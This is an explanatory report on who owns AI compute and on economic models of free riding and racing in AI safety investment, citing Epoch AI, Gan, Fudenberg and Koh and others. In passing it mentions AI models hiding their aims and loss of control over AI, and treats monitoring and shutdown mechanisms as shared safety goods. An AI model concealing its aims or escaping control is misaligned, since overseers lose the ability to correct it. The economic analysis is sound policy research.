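# Who provides shared safety capacity when AI computing power is privately owned

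## Who owns AI compute, and what counts as shared safety capacity

Artificial intelligence models train and run on large numbers of specialised chips. The chips, their data centres and the electricity they use are together called compute, and private companies own most of the world's supply. Much of the work that makes AI safer protects people and companies that paid nothing towards it. This work includes publishing research on how models fail, testing models independently, sharing defences against theft and keeping equipment ready for emergencies. Economic theory predicts that separate owners, each acting in its own financial interest, will provide too little of it. How far this prediction applies to AI depends partly on how many owners there are and how large the biggest one is.

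### Owners and users of compute

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases these estimates on company accounts, analysts and press reports. Google is the largest owner by a clear margin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in processors it designed itself. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. The remaining quarter or so includes the chips of smaller cloud companies, a few developers with their own data centres, and public supercomputers such as Britain's.

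The H100-equivalent is a rough unit because it doesn't account for differences in memory and software. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 processors counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Two of the best-known AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, because both run advertising and recommendation systems on the same sort of chips and Google also rents a large part of its fleet to customers. The estimates of use below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), with 90% confidence intervals.

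| Company | Owned, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Used by its AI lab, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | no estimate |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | no estimate |
| Meta | about 2.3 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| Oracle | just over 1 | no estimate |
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
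| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | most of what it uses | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) |

The ownership column counts chips sold, about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, while the use column counts chips that are running. Chips take weeks or months to install, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. OpenAI had perhaps 10% to 15% of them, and the five labs in the table together probably had less than half.

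These totals are already old. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year. The five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, 87% more than a year before, according to Chen (2026) in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*. The shares will probably stay accurate for longer than the totals, though companies' roles are changing. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent a whole data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI, and it reportedly plans to buy a large number of its own chips.

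AI computing power is privately owned. No one holds a majority, but five firms together hold more than two thirds. The people who decide how much safety testing a model gets usually work for its developer, which may rent its computing power. A legal duty on owners would fall on Microsoft and Oracle, a duty on developers would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic, and both would fall on Google.

### Private chips and public findings

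Economists call a good rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep out those who do not pay. A chip is rival because no other lab can use it while one lab trains on it, and excludable because a cloud company can cut off a customer who stops paying. This makes it a private good. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, ranks compute as the most clearly rival of the resources that go into AI, and notes that owners can easily meter it and deny it to others.

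A public good is neither rival nor excludable. A published finding about why a certain safety filter fails is an example, because every lab can apply it at once and the lab that did the work has no practical way to charge the others. If the lab kept the finding to itself or shared it only with paying partners, it would still be non-rival but excludable. Economists call this a club good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives academic journals as an example.

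Test methods come close to being public goods too, because any number of labs can run the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions) without using it up. But somebody has to maintain it, as Garrido-Merchán points out, because a neglected benchmark becomes contaminated, meaning that its questions end up in training data and high scores then mean little.

A shortage of chips is therefore a different problem from a shortage of safety findings. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of using a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, when demand exceeded supply. That gave anyone able to build more chips good reason to do so. The shortage to look for is in safety findings, tests and similar help, because no price rises when these are missing and buyers have no way to signal what they lack.

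Shared safety capacity means people, compute, equipment and knowledge that lower risk for more parties than the one that pays for them. The inputs to safety research (compute, money and skilled staff) are rival and excludable, as Blomquist and colleagues note, while the knowledge it produces is often neither. Equipment can be hard to classify. A cluster of chips reserved for testing dangerous models can serve only a limited number of labs in a given week, but its existence makes many other parties somewhat safer.

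Two further terms help explain why such capacity might fall short. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), a primer from the International Monetary Fund, describes an externality as an effect of production, consumption or investment on people outside the transaction that the price leaves out. The effect can be harmful, like smoke from a factory, or helpful, like a published finding. Free riding is benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. An owner of compute can free ride on another owner's safety research. A person who owns no compute and is harmed by a misused model is affected by an externality but is not free riding.

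### Ten owners and one safety project

Suppose ten owners hold equal amounts of compute, and a safety project, such as a test for dangerous behaviour, costs 4 and is worth 1 to each of them. Together they would gain 10 for a cost of 4, but an owner that funds the project alone pays 4 and gets 1, so none does. They could split the bill at 0.4 each, which would leave every owner 0.6 better off. That agreement would be fragile because all ten can see that an owner that stayed out while the other nine paid would still get the full 1.

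If one owner holds half of all the compute and gains are proportional to ownership, the project is worth 5 to that owner and costs 4. The owner therefore funds it, and the smaller owners benefit without paying. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states, which might set and enforce AI safety standards for their own reasons and protect others in the process.

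The actual industry sits between the two cases. If gains follow ownership, an owner with a share *s* of the compute will pay for a project whenever *s* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *V* is the project's total value to all owners and *C* is its cost. In the example, Google's quarter would bring it 2.5, which is less than the cost of 4. Google would pay only for projects whose total value is more than four times their cost. One of ten equal owners would need a total value of more than ten times the cost, and an owner with half the compute would need more than twice. Some safety work is surely worth more than four times its cost, so the theory predicts that private owners will supply some shared capacity, but much less than they should.

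The assumption that gains follow ownership is crude, because a cloud company that only rents out chips may gain less from a safer model than the developer that rents them. If so, the relevant shares are the developers' shares of compute use. OpenAI, the largest developer by this measure, used no more than about 15% of working compute at the end of 2025, which would put the bar closer to seven times the cost.

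The analysis so far leaves out the public. Merging all ten owners into one company, or getting them to agree perfectly, would end free riding but would do nothing about harm to outsiders. For example, another project might cost 12, be worth 10 to the owners together, and spare outsiders harm worth 15. Its total benefit to society would be 25, but the merged company would still reject it because it would pay 12 and get back only 10.

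To change that company's decision, somebody has to make the 15 count in its accounts or pay in its place. Finance & Development's *Externalities*, another explainer from the International Monetary Fund, lists the usual means: taxes on the harmful activity, and subsidies or direct public provision for public goods and basic research. It also mentions bargaining between the parties where property rights are clear enough. Bargaining looks unpromising here because the people a misused model might hurt are numerous, scattered and mostly unaware of the risk beforehand.

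Nobody has a good figure for the harm to outsiders. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, treat this harm as a market failure that makes AI risk hard to manage. They argue that companies have weaker reasons to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Their example is non-consensual intimate imagery, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the cost of building the model. Victims can seek compensation under existing law, which would shift some of the cost to the company. But model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility for what a system does, and Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether current liability rules can handle this. Their argument about incentives establishes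 that companies leave out the 15 for harm to outsiders, but not whether the true number is 1 or 1,000.

The same passage also describes how a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. This competition is a separate cause from free riding because it can cut spending even on safety work that protects only the firm's own users. Economists have built formal models of the resulting race. Merging the owners would end both the race and the free riding, but it would bring the drawbacks of a monopoly, and the merged firm would still not account for effects on the public.

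### How separate efforts combine

The ten-owner example treats a safety project as something an owner either buys or doesn't. Most safety work comes in varying amounts, so the result depends heavily on how the owners' contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally added contributions together, and described two other rules of practical importance. If three owners contribute 2, 3 and 5 units of effort, the group has 10 units when total effort counts, 5 when only the largest contribution counts, and 2 when only the smallest counts.

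Much research follows the rule of addition. Each extra hour spent hunting for flaws in a model, repeating experiments or testing a defence against new attacks adds to the total findings, whoever pays for it. Each owner pays the full cost of its own contribution but gets only a fraction of the benefit, as in the ten-owner problem.

A single discovery can work differently. If one lab finds and publishes a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its aims, the other labs gain little by finding it again, and the owners who put in 2 and 3 have wasted their money. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, placed the technical problem of building safe AI in this class, using a scheme from the economist Scott Barrett. His example is defence against asteroids, where one country may have enough at stake to pay for everybody. But AI Impacts was considering a future where governments run AI development,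 and it expected a substantial attempt at the technical problem only if those governments were not racing one another.

Security against theft is the clearest case of the weakest-link rule. A developer that serves one model from several companies' data centres has to keep a copy in each, and a thief needs only one. If four sites are well guarded and the fifth is not, the model can be stolen from the fifth, and the money spent guarding the other four achieves little. Renting from many owners makes this more pressing, because the developer does not run the buildings.

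The three rules give owners different reasons to contribute. Under the best-effort rule, the owner who put in 2 can cut its contribution to nothing without any loss to itself or the group. Under the weakest-link rule, if it cuts from 2 to 1, everyone, itself included, gets only 1. Free riding should therefore be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-effort rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had subjects play games under all three rules and found this pattern strongly confirmed. They offered it as one explanation of why people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Their subjects were not companies with billions of dollars at stake, so the ranking of the rules probably applies to AI better than the measured amounts of free riding do.

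Heavy free riding does not always cause a shortage, however. When only the best effort counts, it makes sense for one owner to do the work and the others to free ride. A shortage can occur when no owner has a large enough stake to start, or when each expects another to. With weakest-link goods, nearly every owner contributes, but only enough to match the least able or least willing member of the group, so the common level can be very low. Even owners who match each other perfectly have no reason to count the public's losses from a stolen model.

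The remedy depends on the type of good. In Barrett's scheme, as AI Impacts reproduces it, weakest-link goods need universal minimum standards, sometimes with money for those who cannot meet them. Best-effort goods need a decision about what to do and who pays, and enforcement is not normally difficult. Goods that depend on total effort need both cost sharing and enforcement, which is why climate agreements are so hard to keep. Barrett adds a class that Hirshleifer's three rules do not cover, mutual restraint, in which countries provide the good by not doing something. AI Impacts puts avoiding a race to build superhuman AI in that class, alongside the non-use of nuclear weapons.

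### AI safety as a global public good

Several international statements go further and apply the term to AI safety as a whole, alongside a stable climate and the eradication of disease. Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen researchers from British, Chinese, American and other institutions, examined the case for doing so. A safety technique can protect people far beyond the country that developed it, and the harm from a serious failure would cross borders just as easily. Companies pay for safety measures but cannot capture most of the benefit. If that is right, governments have an argument for funding safety themselves and coordinating that funding, with climate and public health institutions as precedents.

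It is less clear exactly what the public good is. The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety had in mind safety protocols and verification methods. The Manhattan Declaration, from the same month, concerned shared scientific understanding. A United Nations advisory body added institutions and the capacity of poorer countries to develop AI. Blomquist and colleagues separate the good itself, safe AI, from the tools for supplying it, some of which are rival or excludable. That distinction seems right, and it suggests judging item by item what counts as a public good. Published test protocols do, but a testing cluster or a team of specialists does not, even if the whole world benefits from its work.

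The label also carries a political risk. People can now say, with some justification, that AI safety is the job of the leading developers and the states where they operate. Once it becomes a good that all humanity must provide, those developers and states may be held less accountable. The ownership figures considerably strengthen this objection. Greenhouse gases come from a vast number of sources, but 71% of AI compute belongs to so few owners that a government could name them all in a statute. Blomquist and colleagues also note that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with national or regional rules and reached international standards later, and they see a similar path for AI. They worry too that companies might invest less in safety research if they had to share the results and still bear the cost.

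Countries that use AI without building it have their own reasons for caution, since they face many of the risks, have little say over the rules, and could get slower access to the technology if safety requirements are strict. Climate negotiators responded to the same complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries accept heavier duties. The definition of a public good includes no comparable principle for deciding who should pay.

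A last difficulty is that some safety research also makes models more capable. A better method for reading a model's internal workings, for example, might help overseers spot danger and also help engineers build a stronger successor. A lab that publishes the method also gives it to its rivals, and a government that shares it may strengthen a competing country. The lab therefore has a reason to withhold the method even if the research is subsidized.

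According to Blomquist and colleagues, tools that monitor for harmful output, testing protocols, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and access controls can be separated fairly cleanly from capability work. Alignment research, reliability improvements and scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check) are much harder to separate. They suggest sharing sensitive material through trusted intermediaries or disclosing it selectively. Competing companies can share the separable work without much harm to their commercial position, so voluntary pooling should start there.

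## Do more owners mean less safety? What economic models find

The race between AI companies to build the most capable model and free riding on safety need different remedies. A fund for shared safety research, for example, would address free riding but leave the companies developing as fast as before. Economists have modelled the race for more than ten years. In most of their models, dividing the industry among more developers makes it more dangerous, though the result depends on how the risks from each firm combine and on what the firms know about each other.

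### The first model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) presents the earliest of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

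Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team makes a small cut to its safety level, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also raises the risk of disaster, but only if this team wins. With *n* teams, the chance of that is 1/*n*. The gain equals the expected loss at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* and *e* both equal 1, the probability is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Teams choose less safety as their number grows because each is less likely to win, so its own cut is less likely to cause a disaster.

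More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the formula gives a 3% risk of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five. With *μ* at 1, where capability matters less and risk-taking more, the risk rises from 56% for two teams to 72% for five. Armstrong and colleagues thought this exception too narrow to act on and recommended encouraging groups to merge.

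Each team in this model chooses once. Nobody can slow down partway, and safety knowledge doesn't build up over time.

### Three labs and a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time. The model follows competing labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers (*i*), capability research (*x*) and safety research (*s*), so that

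*i* + *x* + *s* = 1.

The starting point is 45% for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs decide.

Hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here means a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI. The equation is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × *e*^(−*S*).

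*F* is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period, and *Ḟ* is the speed at which it rises. The term *h* is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and *k* is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies the hazard *λ* at every later stage by 0.36. Adding up *λ* over the period gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

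A slower lab therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the hazard at that level. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If safety research produced no knowledge, *V* would be negative and no lab in the model would have a reason to slow down. In the main calibration, *V* is positive but shrinks as the labs slow, so they stop slowing when another month of delay is no longer worthwhile.

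The first case is a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab. Delay then leaves the labs' relative positions unchanged, so its only cost is that profits arrive later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that cost is 0.25% a month. The labs as a group accept another month of delay whenever *V* is above 0.25%.

A lab that decides alone does a different calculation:

1. It runs one of three equally dangerous projects. If it slows by a month while the others carry on, total hazard falls by only *V*/3. Its two rivals get the same protection free, and it gives their benefit no weight.
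2. It loses the same 0.25% because its profits come later.
3. It also falls behind. One lab wins a prize, which stands for commercial leadership, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. The prize makes up half the value at stake, and at these odds a lost month costs a lab about 2.5% of what it expects to earn.

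The lab therefore accepts the month only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means a *V* of about 8.3%. That hurdle is 33 times the one under a common rule. In general, with *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize that makes up a share *π* of the total value, and a sensitivity *κ* of the odds to arriving early, a racing lab accepts the month if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The shared hazard changes *r* to *Nr*, and the race for the prize accounts for the rest. The shared hazard resembles the ten-owner problem, with restraint as the public good. Labs would hurry to win the prize even if each one took into account all the danger it caused.

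### How much each cause explains

Gan removes each cause in turn. The takeoff time in the second row follows from the model's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | *V* needed for another month's delay | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race for the prize but count all the hazard they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
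| Speed wins no prize, but labs count a third of the hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. If the prize is removed first, the risk drops to 12%, so the prize seems to explain 91% of the reduction. But if labs first count all the hazard they add, the risk drops to 33%, and removing the prize then lowers it by the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the reduction. The prize's average share over the two orders is 65%.

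The order in which the two causes are removed matters because their effects multiply. Counting only a third of the hazard triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. This raises 0.25% to 0.75% when there is no prize, and 2.75% to 8.3% when there is one. Either remedy alone would therefore help a great deal, and the 91% figure alone understates the importance of the shared hazard. The order matters even more if AI is less dangerous than the baseline assumes. With a 25% risk at full speed, the prize explains 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second. The average is 44%, so the shared hazard explains the larger part.

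### More labs, one careful lab and more safety research

In Gan's model, adding labs makes each one race harder. As the number of labs rises from two to three to four, the hurdle rises from 5.0% to 8.3% to 10.6%, capability research's share of compute from 11% to 50% to 95%, and the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 75% to 81%. A fifth lab has no further effect, because research already takes all compute except the 5% reserved for safety. Gan holds the industry's total hazard at any given pace constant as labs are added, so the increase in risk comes entirely from incentives.

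A single careful lab achieves little. If one of three cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same cut would achieve if it applied to all three. A milder cut to 10% leaves the risk at 68%, against 52% if all three made it. A voluntary pledge by all three would also be unstable, because at the agreed pace *V* is 0.25%, far below the 8.3% needed to keep a lab from speeding up again. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, sets no limit on speed, so it does not change that threshold. In the real industry, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well these work over the long term.

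Extra safety research reduces risk less than it otherwise would, because labs respond by speeding up. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5% lowers the hazard, which reduces the benefit of another month of delay. The labs then raise capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With a common research rule and the same safety share, the risk is 4.1%. Most of that reduction comes from the research rule, which lowers the risk to 5.8% even when safety gets only 5% of compute.

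These labs have nothing left for customers, because 75% and 25% use up all their compute. That costs them nothing in the model, where income from customers doesn't count towards a lab's payoff. A real lab that rents its chips needs the income to pay the rent, so the model probably overstates how far labs would speed up. (Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute is the subject of Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).)

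Pooling safety research might make each month of safety work more productive without using more of any lab's compute. In Gan's model, accumulating safety knowledge 25% faster would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same pace. But the labs speed up in response, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the higher rates of learning in the paper, this speed-up cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. On these figures, shared safety research keeps most of its benefit even if nobody restrains the race.

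### Which numbers are assumptions

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. The three companies come from the same example, as does a 40% risk under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan uses that 40% to set how quickly safety research reduces hazard. The 5% safety share, the growth of compute, the discount rate and the size of the prize are also assumptions. The 69 months and the 6% are results that depend on all of these inputs.

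Much of the prize's importance also follows from the method. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then chose the sensitivity of the prize to produce that result. Discounting and the shared hazard supply only 0.75% of the 8.3%, so the prize has to supply the rest. The exercise shows how strong a race would have to be to explain such haste, but it does not measure how strongly the prize influences real labs.

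The method fails if AI is much safer than assumed. Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8%, no value of the prize makes 50% research the labs' choice, because discounting and the shared hazard alone push them past that level. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though these estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed. Even at 10%, the labs together would still prefer to slow down, because *V* is 0.63% at the racing pace, above the 0.25% that a common rule requires. The case for some coordination therefore depends less on a high risk than the case for blaming the prize does.

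Few governments would impose the common rule in its pure form, because it almost stops capability research for years. A rule that can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months seems a better guide to what a politically possible rule might achieve. Under that limit, the best research share is 7.7%, and the risk is 47%.

The model's main limitation for studying the supply of shared safety capacity is that it fixes every lab's safety share in advance. Because labs don't choose how much to spend on safety, the model can't show whether competition makes them spend less.

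### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm chooses how to divide scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. Dividing the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. This model fits the question of who controls compute better than Gan's experiment, in which every new lab brings its own chips, because the world's stock of chips in any given month is roughly fixed. Under this model, splitting that stock among more developers would leave less of it for safety.

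Market size also determines whether firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. The expected value is positive below a critical size and negative above it, but firms race even when it is negative. Dziuda, in an article by the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. This could explain why some executives publicly warn about AI while spending billions to build it. They may also want regulation, since a rule that binds every firm relieves each of the pressure to keep up.

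More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because each firm can pay for safety as well as speed. Cutting the supply of chips could then make development less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety before speed could also help, partly by making private firms more cautious.

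UChicago Harris also reports that when one company convincingly commits to a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond much less reliably. They slow down if the prize is large compared with what a lab would keep without winning, and speed up if it is small. For small changes, the model's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between the two. Whether a careful lab gets its rivals to slow down or only loses ground to them therefore depends on the relative size of the prize, which nobody has measured.

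*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that a single developer is safest and two rivals are most dangerous, with each further rival making the race less reckless. Developers in this model choose how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions improve a developer's chance of winning, but the loosest choice alone determines the risk of catastrophe, as in a weakest-link problem. Further rivals reduce recklessness because, with more of them, loosening restrictions a little improves a developer's chance of winning by less, while adding just as much to the risk that the developer itself will perish.

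This result holds only if the prize is small. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that a third rival makes matters worse if a developer values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. Polborn's and Gan's results differ mostly because their models add up danger differently. In Gan's baseline, each new lab reduces every lab's share of the total hazard, so each lab takes less account of the danger it creates. When Gan gives each lab a fixed hazard, the incentive from the prize follows the same formula as in Polborn's model and peaks at three labs. Total risk still rises up to five labs, the most that Gan tested, because more labs can fail.

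In all three models, two rivals are more dangerous than one developer. The effect of a fourth or fifth lab is much less certain, but it is more relevant to an industry with at least five large labs. In Gan's baseline, a merger that reduced five labs to four would leave the risk at 81%. If each lab carries a fixed hazard of its own, the same merger would lower the risk.

### When two firms can hold back

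Some heads of AI companies say they would slow down if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange, and their later paper works out when restraint can hold without enforcement.

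In that later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to a top speed of 1. Safety research and institutions raise a safety threshold at a steady speed *g*, which is below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means both firms advance together at the speed of the threshold.

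The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

- If the hazard from racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The danger is smaller than the growth in profits that both firms would give up by pacing.
- If the hazard is between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
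- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because even a firm whose rival never slows down gains from a spell of caution.

With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and a safety threshold that moves at half the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing then earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing, which is enough to keep both firms racing. Agreement matters most between the two cutoffs, because it would only have to change what each firm expects the other to do.

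Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs. When the threshold moves at 0.9 of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much milder danger can sustain restraint. Safety research shared by both firms would therefore encourage restraint as well as provide protection. Gan's labs respond to better safety by racing faster, so the two models imply different side effects of shared safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch and react to each other over time, while Gan's labs choose one research share and keep it. The first assumption seems more realistic for a few large companies that follow each other closely, but no data yet show which response to better safety is more common. Neither model explains who pays for safety research, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the threshold rises by itself.

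Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range. If a firm can hide its best model for some months, it can race ahead and build a lead before its rival reacts. The longer the gap between internal development and release, the more tempting this becomes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an evaluator such as METR that works inside the company. An evaluator trusted by every lab would be an unusual kind of shared safety capacity, because it would find faults in the labs' models and its reports would also help competitors restrain themselves.

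Armstrong and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that knowing more about rivals' capabilities raises the danger. In their model, teams choose once and cannot react to each other, so learning that a rival is close behind only encourages them to take more risk. Information helps when a firm can respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint too.

Even then it helps only if the firms trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm can stop for good but suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. With low trust, both race until disaster strikes, and with high trust, two rational firms almost always stop. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting a rival's stop more quickly can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first.

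### Developers, landlords and one big firm

All these models of the race count developers rather than compute owners. OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost no chips, count as full competitors, while Oracle, which owns over a million H100-equivalents, would not appear unless it entered the race. The number of racing labs would stay the same if Google had to sell its data centres and rent them back, or if one company bought every data centre in the world and rented them to today's labs. Separate ownership of compute therefore does not in itself cause the race.

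Companies that rent computing power to AI labs could still influence safety. A company that controlled most of the supply could demand the same safety conditions from every lab, whereas today a lab that disliked one company's terms could try another. But the company would need a reason to give up rent from labs that refused, and none of these models includes one.

Free riding on safety research can occur without a race, so a speed limit on capability research would not eliminate it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies everyday errors, such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, when one developer sells its model to several competing firms. Competition generally makes these firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since a firm with fewer costly accidents can take business from the others. The developer, however, may spend too little,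 because its safety training improves the model for every customer but the fees it negotiates don't return the full benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a similar view of exploratory safety research, where the costs come early and other companies share the findings.

A merger of all the developers would end the race and the free riding between them, but not the shortfall in Tsoy's model, which has only one developer. The merged firm would also ignore harm to the public, like the merged company in the ten-owner example. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms lose only their profits in a disaster. In *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist stops at the least advanced level at which the two rivals might stop, but only because the danger to its own profits then outweighs the gain from going further. Gan's common rule has the same limit because it maximises the labs'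 combined earnings. The 6% is the risk that suits the labs, and the public might want a lower one.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) state that a monopolist would release a risky model at the right time for society exactly when two ratios are equal. The first is the harm the firm would not pay for divided by the harm it would pay for, and the second is the benefit to consumers divided by the firm's profit. Suppose a model earns the firm 10 and gives consumers a further 20. The second ratio is then 2, so if a failure would cause harm of 15, the firm should be liable for 5, leaving 10 unpaid. If the harm were 100 and the liability still 5, the first ratio would be 19, and the firm would tend to release too early. The two ratios would match only by luck or through well-designed liability.

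Competition doesn't always speed up release in this model. Suppose testing before release is unreliable, and two firms' systems are so alike that one firm's experience after release reveals whether the other's system is safe. Each firm may then wait for its rival to take the risk of releasing first, which leads to less early release than the two would jointly choose. The usual race to the bottom occurs when testing is more reliable, and it is more likely when the first firm to release gains a large advantage.

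One big firm would have drawbacks that the race models leave out. Gan's model has no prices, so it can't show what customers would lose to a monopoly. Choi and colleagues point out that when many organisations depend on a few AI systems, one flaw can disrupt all of them at once. That dependence would be greatest with a single developer. There would also be fewer independent attempts at safety discoveries that only one lab needs to make. A common rule on research pace would avoid most of these problems because it keeps the labs separate. It would still raise competition-law questions, because rivals that meet to agree on their pace could also agree on their prices.

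In an ideal case that Gan analyses, complete openness ends the race without a merger. Every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, so all labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also advances the whole industry, so it affects the shared hazard and the shared arrival date in the same proportion. Each lab therefore makes the same trade-off between danger and delay as it would under a common rule, and research slows to the same pace. The model assumes that contributing research costs nothing. If it does cost something, free riding on published capability findings would presumably slow the labs further.

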